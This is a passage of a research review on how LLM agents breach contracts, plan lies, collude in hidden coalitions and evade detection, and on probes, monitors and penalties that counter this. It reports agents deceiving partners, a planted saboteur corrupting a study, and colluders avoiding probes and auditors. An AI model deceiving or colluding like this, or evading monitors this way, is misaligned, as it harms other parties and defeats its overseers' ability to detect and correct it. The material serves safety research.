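The models nearly always responded to a partner's breach. When paired with a program that never paid or delivered, they stopped keeping their side of the agreement in 89.5% to 100% of the games where they had the chance. Some were slow to stop. In the caterer's role, Claude Opus 5 lost an average of $19.60 before it stopped, Gemini lost $11.40 and GPT-5.6 Sol lost nothing.

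When the researchers told the models either not to break a contract first or that they would deal with the same partner again, rates of first breach fell from 16–90% to 2.8–13.1%. The models also earned less. Customers' earnings fell towards those of the program that always complied, and caterers' earnings fell well below that level.

### Promises about the next move

A contract can fail because a party later changes its mind or runs out of money. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests instead whether agents already intend to break a promise when they make it. In each round, five agents privately wrote down what they planned to do and say, announced their moves one after another, and then chose their actual moves. Afterwards they rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick played six games of ten rounds, with 20 repetitions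 of each set-up.

No model consistently kept or broke its announcements across games. Claude never broke one in a game where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, but broke 62% of them in a game where one player has to volunteer to accept a loss for the group. GPT-5.2's rate ranged from 15% in the lowest-effort game to 97% in the Diner's Dilemma, where five diners split a bill equally and each is tempted to order the expensive meal. Llama's ranged from 10% in a fishing game to 99% in a game about a bar that is only enjoyable when fewer than half the players go.

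In the set-ups with the most broken announcements, the agent's private plan already contained the lie more than 90% of the time. In the volunteering game, however, GPT-5.2 had planned only 4.5% of its broken announcements. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the choice. The prompt may also have encouraged lying, since it asked the agent separately what it planned to do and what it would say.

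An agent can break its announcement without defecting. In the Diner's Dilemma, groups of Llama agents usually announced the expensive meal and then ordered the cheap one, earning 2.99 each out of a possible 3.00. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often, but they ordered the expensive meal and earned only 2.00 each. A monitor that counted broken announcements would have rated the two groups about equally bad.

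A rising trust score does not always indicate cooperation either. When one Claude agent joined four GPT-5.2 agents in the same game, nearly all of them began by promising to order the cheap meal and then ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they truthfully announced that they would order the expensive meal, and their trust ratings had risen from about 1.3 to 4.0. They had learned to predict one another, but they still did not cooperate, and payoffs stayed at 2.00 throughout.

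Llama did badly in mixed groups, apparently because it treated announcements as commitments. When the others promised to order cheap meals, it ordered one, then paid a share of the expensive meals they ordered instead. A single Llama agent averaged 0.82 a round among four GPT-5.2 agents, which averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents it averaged 0.02, compared with their 2.62. These gaps lasted all ten rounds and were wider when Llama spoke last, after hearing everyone else. In most of the other games the gaps were much smaller.

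### After a betrayal

In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) examined how agents respond to a partner that lies every time. Four agents played a stag hunt for five rounds. If all four hunted the stag, each got 10. An agent that hunted a hare got 3 whatever the others did, and one that hunted the stag without everyone's help got nothing. Before each round, every agent broadcast one word. In the main test, one agent was a script that always said "stag" and then hunted a hare.

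The other agents chose to hunt the stag 98% of the time in the first round but only 43% of the time in the second. Mixtral-8x22B and DeepSeek-V3 usually stopped hunting the stag for good after the first betrayal, while Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B usually kept trying. In one game, Qwen noted after four failures that a player had consistently hunted hares, but then suggested that the repeated friendly words might indicate growing trust. The models that stopped had an average payoff of 2.42 a round, compared with 0.45 for those that continued.

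However, stopping did not punish the liar, which got 3 in every round regardless. The experiment therefore measures whether agents protect themselves, but gives little evidence about whether they would punish a defector. In the report-sharing game, an agent that withheld its report would both protect itself and punish the defector, because withholding also lowers the defector's payoff.

A model's type could vary with group size. In groups of four, GPT-4o settled permanently on hunting hares in all 27 games with the liar, sometimes from the first round, before anyone had lied. In groups of five or six, it did so in only 10 of 27 games. The other agents were less likely to stop cooperating with a liar that cheated only half the time. They still hunted the stag in 61% of their choices, and the liar earned 11% more than they did.

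Llama models show a similar weakness in three of these studies. Llama 3.3 kept hunting the stag, and Llama 4 kept ordering the cheap meal. In the SODE tests, Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 28 percentage points more often just after a betrayal than after mutual cooperation, while the reasoning models cooperated 49 points less often. These are too few models to show whether the cause is the training method, model size or something else, but the results suggest that a defector could gain by finding out which model its partner runs on.

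### One uncooperative member in a group

Agents that share a resource may be unable to contain defection even if they respond to it. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) had four copies of a model share a fishery, a pasture or a pollution limit for up to 12 rounds. In each round, the agents talked and then decided how much to take.

In some groups, one agent followed a plan for misbehaving. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote several plans, chose the one that scored best on criteria including gain, persuasiveness and difficulty of detection, and revised it after every round. The plans covered six kinds of behaviour, including greed, false promises, threats and panic buying.

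| Model | Rounds survived, no planned defector | Rounds survived, one planned defector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Only the two GPT models always sustained the resource when no agent was instructed to defect. The weaker models often exhausted it even then, so a collapse in their groups is poor evidence of defection. The experiment also doesn't show how often models misbehave unprompted, because the researchers told the uncooperative agent to misbehave.

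Punishment was one of the six behaviours and did the least damage. In a sample plan, the agent warns the others not to take more than 8 units in a round. When one of them takes 15, the agent takes 40 in every remaining round. This is grim trigger applied to a shared resource, and it hurts the members that kept to the limit as much as the one that broke it. Fudenberg and Maskin's team with a single shared reward had the same problem. The threat did relatively little harm only because the agent waited to carry it out until another member had taken too much. The groups had no way to fine or exclude just the offender.

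### Do the results reflect the test or the agents?

The training data of language models surely includes much about the prisoner's dilemma, so the models may be repeating textbook answers. CoopEval offers some evidence for this. The models it tested did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because the game is simple or common in training data. Familiarity could therefore make models look better at sustaining cooperation than they would be in a new situation.

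But it cannot explain most of the defection. Without a mechanism, the newer models also defected in the traveller's dilemma and the simultaneous trust game, which researchers had apparently never tested on AI agents. The catering contract is not a textbook game. Sajja and colleagues also rewrote it as contracts for hotel cleaning and for hosting AI models, with the same structure and larger sums, and the models were still often the first to break their contracts. Claude Opus 5 did so in 32% of the catering games and 44% of the hotel-cleaning games, averaged over both roles and all types of partner.

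Sensitivity to wording is a more serious problem. El Mir and colleagues ran a stag hunt without a liar, in which each agent saw the messages of only two of the other three. Changing a few sentences of the prompt raised the share of choices to hunt the stag from 35% to 100%. The prompt with the lower rate mentioned the limit on messages and asked agents to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate. The other prompt did neither, and also left out the number of players.

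In the SODE tests, Qwen3-8B often defected after calculating the expected payoff of only one round. It cooperated more often with generous partners than with exploitative ones, by 53 percentage points. This gap grew to 80 points when one added sentence reminded the model that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total. An instruction-tuned model did not improve with the reminder.

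CoopEval used the same prompt format for every mechanism, so a different wording might raise or lower all the scores without changing their order. The shared format only partly solves the problem of wording, because each mechanism needs its own description. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that their way of presenting the fuller reputation record may have done harm. The large differences between mechanisms seem more reliable than the exact scores, and a single score such as 0.59 should not be used to estimate how often deployed agents will cooperate.

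Critics can also object that a model told to maximise its points will naturally be selfish. Tewolde and colleagues chose this instruction deliberately, to test whether a mechanism works when agents care only about their own payoff. If a model also cared about its partner's points, the game might no longer be a dilemma. Tewolde adds that a platform's operator cannot assume that every agent on it has received the same moral instruction, or that agents would keep following it under pressure to earn more.

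That is a good defence of the comparison between mechanisms, but it means the defection rates describe only agents whose owners ask for profit and say nothing about keeping promises. Breaches fell under Sajja and colleagues' instructions, which shows how much this omission matters. If Alder tells its agent to honour contracts, the agent will probably break fewer of them, but Alder still cannot see what Birch has told its agent.

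## Experiments: detecting defectors and hidden coalitions

Alder cannot see what Birch has told its agent, so it has to judge that agent by other evidence. The table lists five kinds of evidence, each with an innocent explanation.

| Evidence | What might look suspicious | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Birch keeps getting better deals than Alder and Cedar | Birch's agent negotiates better |
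| Messages | Birch's agent gives vague answers about a supplier | Its records are incomplete |
| Checks of work | Alder's agent finds a supplier missing from Birch's report | Birch's agent made a filing mistake |
| Patterns of interaction | Birch's and Cedar's agents exchange many private messages | The two companies share a warehouse |
| Internal states | Activity inside the model resembles that of agents told to collude | The agent received such an instruction and refused it |

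A single agent may be disloyal, as Birch's was when it left a supplier out of its report. Two agents may also form a hidden coalition, in which they are loyal to each other but not to the wider group. Birch's and Cedar's agents would do this if they exchanged complete reports with each other but both left their best suppliers out of the reports they sent to Alder. Such a coalition is harder to find because its members can vouch for each other, and each one's behaviour may look normal until someone compares the two.

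### Why a good test accuses honest agents

Suppose that 5 of 100 agents are defectors, and that a test catches 90% of defectors but wrongly flags 5% of honest agents. On average, it flags 4.5 defectors and 4.75 of the 95 honest agents. More than half of the flagged agents are therefore honest, although the test classifies nearly 95% of all agents correctly. By the thresholds for q and ε given earlier, such a test may be good enough to deter defection, but it is a poor basis for expelling agents.

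If the false alarm rate falls to 1%, the test flags only about one honest agent, and 83% of its accusations are correct. Another remedy is to test the flagged agents again. A second test with the original error rates would again flag about four defectors and, on average, 0.24 honest agents, but only if its errors are independent of the first test's. Tests that rely on the same transcript may well make the same mistake.

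False accusations are a bigger problem when testing for hidden coalitions than for individual defectors, because there are so many possible coalitions. A hundred agents form 4,950 pairs. If one pair is colluding and a test wrongly flags 1% of the others, it will produce about 49 false accusations and at most one true one.

### Reading messages and checking work

Messages usually take less effort to examine than other evidence, but a reader can mistake an agent's tone for a sign of guilt. In an experiment in *Modal Logic Neural Networks* (2025), six copies of a language model negotiated a budget, and one of them was a saboteur. The same model then judged the transcript. It identified the saboteur in all 15 runs when the saboteur changed its position blatantly, but in only 3 of 15 when the saboteur shifted politely and an honest agent was loud. In the second case, the judge tended to name the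 loud agent, while a method that checked whether each agent's statements were consistent with one another found the saboteur in 12 of 15 runs.

Checking an agent's work is more direct, but it takes time or money. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) used the cost of checking to measure trust. Four agents had to assemble a four-part password, and each knew the answer to only one part. An agent could pay a coin to work out another's part or volunteer a complete password. A correct password freed the team, and the survivors kept their remaining coins. A wrong one killed the volunteer. If nobody volunteered in a round, one agent died at random.

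Three of the agents ran on the model under test. The fourth was a script that gave right or wrong answers on a schedule. Chen counted how often the three model agents paid for checks, and compared this with how often they did so without memory of earlier games. The more memory reduced a model's checks, the more it trusted its teammates.

| Checks per game | No memory | Reliable partner | Partner failed once, in the first game |
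|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The four more capable models cut their checks by roughly 60% to 85% when their partner was reliable. A single failure in the first game affected the models very differently. Gemini 3.1 Pro went on checking about as often as if it had no memory, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked no more than it did with a partner that never failed. Failures could also break established trust. When the partner failed twice after three good games, Opus's checks rose to 2.5 per game and Sonnet's to 2.9.

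The models also differed in which teammates they checked. After one early failure, GPT-5.1 aimed 48% of its checks at the teammate that had failed, compared with 7% when it had no memory. The two Claude models kept aiming about a quarter of their checks at the teammate that had failed, so they checked teammates that had never failed just as often.

Trust recovered more slowly than it formed, and the timing of failures mattered more than their number. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the culprit after two failures in a row, but only 24% when the two failures were four games apart. For Opus, the figures were 53% and 37%. Chen suggests that agents see two adjacent failures as a pattern of unreliability but rarely connect two scattered ones. A group would therefore do better to count each member's failures than to rely on its agents' impressions. These results come from only five to ten runs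 per condition. The script also gained nothing from its errors, so the experiment shows how agents respond to unreliability but not whether they can distinguish it from defection.

More checking did not make teams safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked most and had the lowest survival rate in the scenarios with failures, 44% compared with 84% for GPT-5.1. Nearly all of its deaths happened because nobody had volunteered a password. Cautious agents would do better in a game that penalised delay less, but real deadlines can also penalise delay.

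Detection also depends on what an auditor checks. In *How Do AI Agents Handle a Traitor in Their Midst?*, six OpenAI agents carried out a scientific study, and one had secret instructions that would distort the results. When this agent corrupted raw data, its teammates could compare the data with what theory predicted, and in one run they left that part of the study out. When it controlled the analysis, it documented its distortion as a method, and the auditor confirmed that the numbers were consistent and approved them. Auditors tended to check whether a step was documented and less often whether it was justified. Their instructions probably encouraged this habit, and the experiment included only six runs with a saboteur, all on one small model.

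### The cost of suspicion

Agents can also protect themselves by trusting one another less. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent made decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could identify the liar from contradictions, but nobody had warned it that a scout might lie. When the scout lied more often, the accuracy of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model stayed near 85%, while that of its Sonnet models fell to about 62%.

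Another test required agents to listen to a dissenter. Four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents knew other facts that should have led the group to choose the better one. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17% to 36%.

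Anthropic concludes that no single level of suspicion can solve both problems, because agents that are more suspicious of everyone are more likely to dismiss a lone dissenter who is right, while agents that are more open to everyone are easier to manipulate. Anthropic infers this from two separate tests, neither of which varied how suspicious the agents were. Mythos 5 did best in both, so better judgement can apparently reduce both kinds of error at once.

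*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (2026) reports a chess experiment in which groups of agents chose moves together, with or without an imposter and with or without instructions to watch for one. The scores below are in hundredths of a pawn.

| | No imposter | One imposter |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | +198 | −116 |
| Warning | +46.5 | +72 |

Warning agents about a possible imposter raised the score by 188 when there was one and lowered it by about 152 when there was none. If these scores are treated as averages, the warning raises the expected score only when the chance of an imposter is above about 45%. In the network of 100 agents with five defectors, a random group of four would contain a defector only 19% of the time. When there was no imposter, the warned agents accused honest teammates. In one game, three of them agreed that a weak player's output was deceptive.

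An unchecked accusation can do harm. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) examined language models playing Werewolf, a game in which some players secretly work against the rest. Larger models were better at identifying hostile players, but after an accusation they still tended to suspect the accused more and the accuser less. The effect was stronger when they already trusted the accuser, even if the accuser was on the werewolves' side. The accused may also believe a false charge, and *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies agents that respond to one by damaging their own correct work. A group therefore has good reason to demand evidence, such as the signed records discussed in the next section, before acting on an accusation.

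### Measuring what a coalition gains

*Colosseum* looks for disloyal groups by comparing what agents write with what they gain. Its agents share tasks such as dividing up software work, scheduling meetings or moving patients through a hospital. The researchers know the payoff from every combination of actions, so besides the team's shortfall from the cooperative optimum they can calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned by changing its own action while the others kept theirs. A coalition's advantage is

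average regret of outsiders − average regret of members.

If each outsider could have earned 4 more and each member only 1 more, the coalition's advantage is 3. Separately, a language model rates the agents' messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

The researchers tested nineteen models by giving two agents in a team a private channel. In one version they changed nothing else, and in the other they also told the pair to maximise their joint payoff. The table compares each version with a team that had only a public channel.

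| | Private channel only | Channel and instruction to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a higher coalition advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose message rating rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The 11 models in the first column are weak evidence of collusion, because about half of the 19 models would show some increase by chance. Across all the models, a private channel alone reliably made messages more collusive, raising their rating by 0.51 on average, but the average change in advantage was too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-4.1-mini gained a significant advantage in a longer test of 50 paired runs, but the researchers had picked it because its first result was high.

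Agents' messages often didn't match their actions. The researchers call it "collusion on paper" when agents plan to collude but then mostly choose ordinary actions. Colluding agents running on Kimi K2, for example, gained no significant advantage even when they moved first. Some other coalitions gained an advantage without sending suspicious messages. An observer who read only the messages would therefore accuse agents that only talked about colluding and miss some that benefited.

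An operator who watches only the team's total result can also miss a coalition. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained an advantage while the hospital's overall performance stayed close to normal.

The measure of advantage also requires someone to specify who is in the coalition. It can show how much Birch and Cedar gain at Alder's expense, but not which of the 4,950 pairs in a network of 100 agents to examine. Calculating it requires the payoffs from actions that nobody took, and these are usually unknown outside a designed task.

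In 40 paired runs with agents instructed to collude, a monitoring model read their private messages and posted any collusion it found on the public board. The coalition's average advantage fell from 3.8 to 0.4.

### Collusion without private messages

Some coalitions leave no private messages to read. In an Anthropic experiment, three to eight agents set prices, each with the same costs and each trying to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

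Agents that share a model may choose the same price without agreeing to, so matching prices are weak evidence of a pact between them. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave a code branch exactly the same name. A better test is to change one agent's price and see how the others respond, as Calvano and colleagues did with their pricing programs.

Other monitors look at patterns of interaction. *SentinelAgent* (2025) represents a running system as a graph and looks for anomalies in single agents, the links between them and longer chains of actions. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives each agent an anomaly score based on its responses and connections, then cuts off agents with high scores. However, an unusual agent is not necessarily disloyal, since an honest member may stand out when most of the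 group is colluding.

A member could also report the coalition, but it might not. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* found no evidence that any of the OpenAI agents in a real 2026 swarm attack had tried to report or stop the others.

### Finding groups from internal states

A neural network's hidden states are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. In *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*, Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) use them to look for groups of agents. They record every agent's hidden states many times and estimate the mutual information between each pair of agents, which is how much knowing one agent's state reduces uncertainty about the other's. They then draw a graph in which each agent is a point and each link is weighted by the pair's mutual information.

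The last step is to split the graph where the links are weakest. For a split into sides A and B, the method tries to minimise

cut/total(A) + cut/total(B),

where "cut" is the combined weight of the links between the two sides and "total" is the sum of all link weights for each agent on that side. Suppose the Alder–Birch and Cedar–Elm links each have a weight of 5, and the other four links have a weight of 1. Splitting the agents into those two pairs cuts four weak links and gives 4/14 + 4/14, or 0.57. Separating Alder from the rest gives 7/7 + 7/21, or 1.33, so the method chooses the pairs. It uses an approximation to avoid trying every split, and it can divide each side again to find smaller groups.

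The first test used 12 agents, each a small network, in three groups of four, with two pairs in each group. The agents learned by trial and error, earning rewards for matching their partners' actions. In four of five runs, the first split kept every group intact, and further splits found all six pairs in every run. When two agents swapped groups during training, the team's reward soon returned to its earlier level, but the method still detected the new groups.

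As a control, Berg and colleagues trained agents separately to follow the same fixed rules. Agents in the same group chose the same action 98.4% of the time, although they had never interacted. Grouping the agents by behaviour produced three false coalitions. The hidden-state method found no meaningful groups, but only because each agent received different random inputs during the measurement. When the agents received the same inputs, this method also produced the false groups.

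This also weakens the first result, because members of each group in that test received the same target signal as part of their input. The method may have detected the shared signal rather than a relationship between the agents. Alder's, Birch's and Cedar's agents all read the same supplier catalogues, so they could look like a coalition for the same reason.

The second test used one small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. The model read short descriptions of four people, and its hidden states at their names stood in for agents. The method recovered the two described teams in all five runs. When the description gave team labels that contradicted who worked with whom, the method grouped the people by label. Links within teams were only about 9% stronger than links between teams, whereas in the example above they were five times stronger. The test shows that a model represents the teams it reads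 about, but it did not involve interacting language-model agents. Berg and colleagues propose the method as a screening tool whose results need further investigation.

An observer also needs every agent's hidden states. The party that runs a model can record them, but independent auditors and rival companies rarely can. If Birch rents its agent's model from a closed provider, even Birch cannot see them.

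### Does a probe detect the choice to collude?

Another way to use internal states is to train a probe, a small classifier that looks for signs of collusion in each agent's internal activity. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes on committee discussions and combined the agents' scores into one for the group. They tested the probes on blackjack games in which players colluded through hidden signals. On each of four models, the best way of combining scores ranked a colluding group above an honest one at least 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet, given the transcripts and some examples, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs.

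In these tests, only the colluders had instructions to collude. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, therefore added agents that received the instruction and refused it. A probe trained with Rose and colleagues' method ranked colluders above refusers only 46% of the time, no better than guessing. A probe trained with refusers as examples of innocent agents reached nearly 100%, but it had mostly learned to recognise the instruction, since its score fell to 61% when the researchers removed the instruction and private messages from the text that the model processed.

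An operator that expelled every agent flagged by the first kind of probe would therefore expel agents for refusing to collude. A probe can still detect the agents' choices to some extent. Mohsin and Rahman trained another probe on agents that all had the same instruction and were free to accept or refuse. With the instruction removed, it ranked colluders above refusers 73% of the time. With the instruction in place, it caught 45% of collusion attempts before the committee voted, at a false alarm rate of 1%. Reading public messages would often not help, because in 57% of attempts no colluder openly argued for the coalition's option before the vote.

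### Defectors that adapt

Most of these tests used defectors that did not respond to the monitor. Chen's unreliable partner followed a schedule, and Anthropic's lying scout lied at a fixed rate. A defector that knows about a monitor may behave differently, so these tests probably overstate how often a monitor would detect a capable opponent. Rose and colleagues cite a later study in which colluding agents learned that a probe was monitoring them. The probe still ranked them above honest agents nearly as well as before, but at a fixed alarm threshold it could catch far fewer of them.

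Rose and colleagues found that their probes only partly transferred to settings where collusion emerged without instruction. In one of these settings, agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes. Mohsin and Rahman found that a threshold set for a given false alarm rate no longer guaranteed that rate when the prompts were worded differently.

Even a moderate loss of accuracy matters when defectors are rare. If the test in the earlier example catches 45% of defectors instead of 90%, it flags on average 2.25 of the five defectors and still 4.75 honest agents, so only about a third of the agents it flags are defectors. Operators therefore need to keep measuring both error rates after deployment, using defectors that can respond to the monitor and honest agents that have refused an invitation to collude.

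## Experiments: penalties and expulsion in lasting groups of AI agents

A group that has identified a defector can fine it, expel it or change the system so that no agent can repeat the offence. In 2026, researchers tried all three on agents that kept working together. Fines stopped most collusion in one experiment but did not stop the main offender in another, so the results on fines seem to conflict.

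### Sanctions and prevention in a simulated town

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) reports 79 runs of a simulated town. The town is a smaller version of Emergence World, an earlier simulation in which ten agents running on xAI's Grok model all died within four days. The researchers rebuilt it from Emergence World's published prompts and logs, and used only Grok because they wanted the hardest case. Ten agents took one turn per simulated hour for two or three days. Four of their 39 tools were crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson.

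The second of the four studies compared ways of dealing with crime. An agent that intimidated another gained 80 points of influence, which raised its pay for work. The table gives totals for five runs of each approach.

| Arrangement | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Sanctions, with proof from witnesses | 267 | 18 |
| Sanctions, with proof from a signed record | 260 | 9 |
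| Crime tools blocked | 0 | 0 |

Sanctions did not lower the total number of crimes in this study. One agent, Anchor, whose profile included an instruction to create conflict, committed about 90% of them. The other nine agents committed fewer crimes under sanctions, but this is weak evidence because there were only five runs under each set of rules, and runs with identical rules varied widely.

Victims reported few of these crimes, because they had to walk to the police station. The third study let agents report from anywhere, and the share of crimes reported rose to about a third. With a signed record of every action, 36 of 39 reports (92%) led to proof, compared with 21 of 50 (42%) with witnesses. The three unproven reports in the signed-record group matched no crime. The study's design largely fixed the witness rate in advance, because the program decided each witness case at random using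 clearance rates from Australian crime statistics.

Agents committed 118 crimes with the signed record and 154 with witnesses. Anchor's crimes fell from 126 with witnesses to 107 with the record, and the other agents' fell from 28 to 11. The record may not explain the whole difference, because the prompts also differed. Agents with the signed record were told that a reported crime "is always proven", while those with witnesses were told only that it may be. As deterrence theory implies, what an agent believes about the chance of detection can matter as much as the true chance.

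Punished agents soon offended again. After 49 of the 57 sanctions, the punished agent committed another crime, and the median time to that crime was one simulated hour. Seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run, which left little time to reoffend. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the sanctions. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them, so reporting was risky.

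The expected fine was too small for this to be a fair test of whether a fine can deter an agent. An offender lost 210 points when a report was proven, but victims and witnesses reported only a third of crimes. Even when the record made proof certain, the expected loss was about 69 points, less than the 80 gained by intimidation. With witnesses it was about 34. To outweigh the gain from intimidation, the penalty would have had to exceed roughly 240 points with the record, or 500 with witnesses. A larger penalty might still have failed to deter Anchor, which treated a report in its written reasoning as further conflict and not as a loss.

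Blocking the crime tools doesn't rely on the agent's motives, because the program refuses each attempt before it takes effect. No crime occurred in any run with full blocking. Signing every action without blocking or punishing anything made no clear difference.

The first study also allowed a fixed number of each crime. No run exceeded its limits, but in one the agents used up their allowance of intimidation and switched to punching. A blocking rule therefore has to cover every harmful action, but can cover only actions a program can recognise. The agents in the town could still lie to one another or plot together against another agent.

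Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite a marketplace experiment by Ng and Shen (2026) whose results also favoured prevention. Among 18 trading agents, a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade did better than either costly sanctions or a court that checked complaints against a public ledger.

### Fines that reduced collusion

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested fines on agents that ran competing firms. Two firms repeatedly decided how much of each of two goods to produce, and the price of each good fell as its total output rose. The firms could not message each other, but they could collude by each specialising in a different good, which gave each a near-monopoly.

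The researchers compared firms with no rule against collusion, firms whose prompts contained a ban, and firms under a ban enforced by a program. They ran each version 90 times, with agents based on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
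| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and collusion between GPT-5 Mini agents was worse with it. The enforcing program checked public production figures for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a good. It first issued a warning, then fined the firm 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200, and as a last resort excluded it from the market for several rounds. A firm that returned to competition could earn credits that reduced its fines.

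Over the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It refused 244 other requests for suspension because the signs of collusion had not lasted long enough.

Several differences could explain why fines worked here and not in the town. A fine could take a whole round's profit, so it was much more likely to outweigh the gain from colluding. Fines also reduced the profit that the firms were pursuing, whereas Anchor wanted conflict, which a sanction can prolong. Each firm also received a notice every round that explained its status and how to recover. The choice of model is a less likely explanation, since the Grok agents responded to enforcement at least as strongly as the others.

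One weakness is that the study measured collusion by market concentration and specialisation, two of the signs that the program punished. A firm might learn to avoid those signs and collude in another way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this.

In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested another financial penalty, an "honesty deposit" that agents lose if someone detects their collusion. The agents controlled robots or other machines. Without the deposit, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 colluded every time. With a deposit of 2,000 or more, collusion fell to nearly zero in most settings.

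But DeepSeek began to collude again when the deposit exceeded 3,000, and at 4,000 it colluded 53% of the time. This does not fit the earlier condition for deposits, under which a larger deposit always deters at least as well as a smaller one. A language model may respond to a large number in its prompt for reasons other than expected payoff, so operators should test the amount they plan to use.

### Collusion that outlasts its reward

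These experiments imposed penalties from the start. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested what ends collusion once it has formed, using a task from *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026). Two agents each check a piece of code, exchange evidence, and then accept or reject each other's work. An agent may accept only if it has received its partner's complete log. The logs are at least 2,000 characters long and messages are limited to 200, so an agent can follow this rule only by rejecting.

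The reward gives agents a reason to break the rule. An agent earns 10 points for correctly judging whether its partner's work is correct, and the work is usually correct, so both agents gain by accepting work they have not verified. This counts as collusion, and in the original study it appeared in 94% of trajectories across ten models. Some pairs openly agreed to collude, while in others one agent privately relaxed the rule.

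Cahyono let pairs of agents play until they had colluded twice, then saved each pair's full history, collecting 15 histories for each of three models. He resumed every history several times and changed one thing each time, so differences between the results don't come from how a pair began to collude. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
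|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

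Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude, so the reward was needed to start collusion but not to sustain it. One DeepSeek agent noted that the reward had ended and that it should still follow the protocol, then accepted the work anyway.

The unexplained penalty had no significant effect. It was also small, only cancelling the 10 points for accepting correct work, so an agent that was sure its partner's work was correct would have scored zero whether it accepted or rejected it. Adding a message that named the violation greatly reduced collusion between GPT-6-Luna agents but had much less effect on the other two models. Explaining a penalty can therefore matter as much as imposing it, though apparently only for some agents.

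Replacing one of the two agents ended joint acceptance of unverified work only if the reward had stopped. Even then, the remaining agent kept accepting such work in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts for the three models, while the newcomer never did. If the reward continued, the newcomer learned to accept it too. Within five episodes, collusion had formed again in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer was a different model.

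The agents' memories sustained the collusion. Cahyono deleted either the past messages, the private reflections or the reasons the agents had given for their verdicts, and collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and deleted part. Deleting the whole memory ended the collusion, but when the reward remained, pairs colluded again in 12%, 79% and 16% of the next five episodes.

The most reliable remedy was to remove the cause of the collusion, the limit on messages. Cahyono lifted it, which let the agents send complete logs. The test then included faulty work, and agents that had previously colluded accepted it in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases for the three models, without any penalty or monitor.

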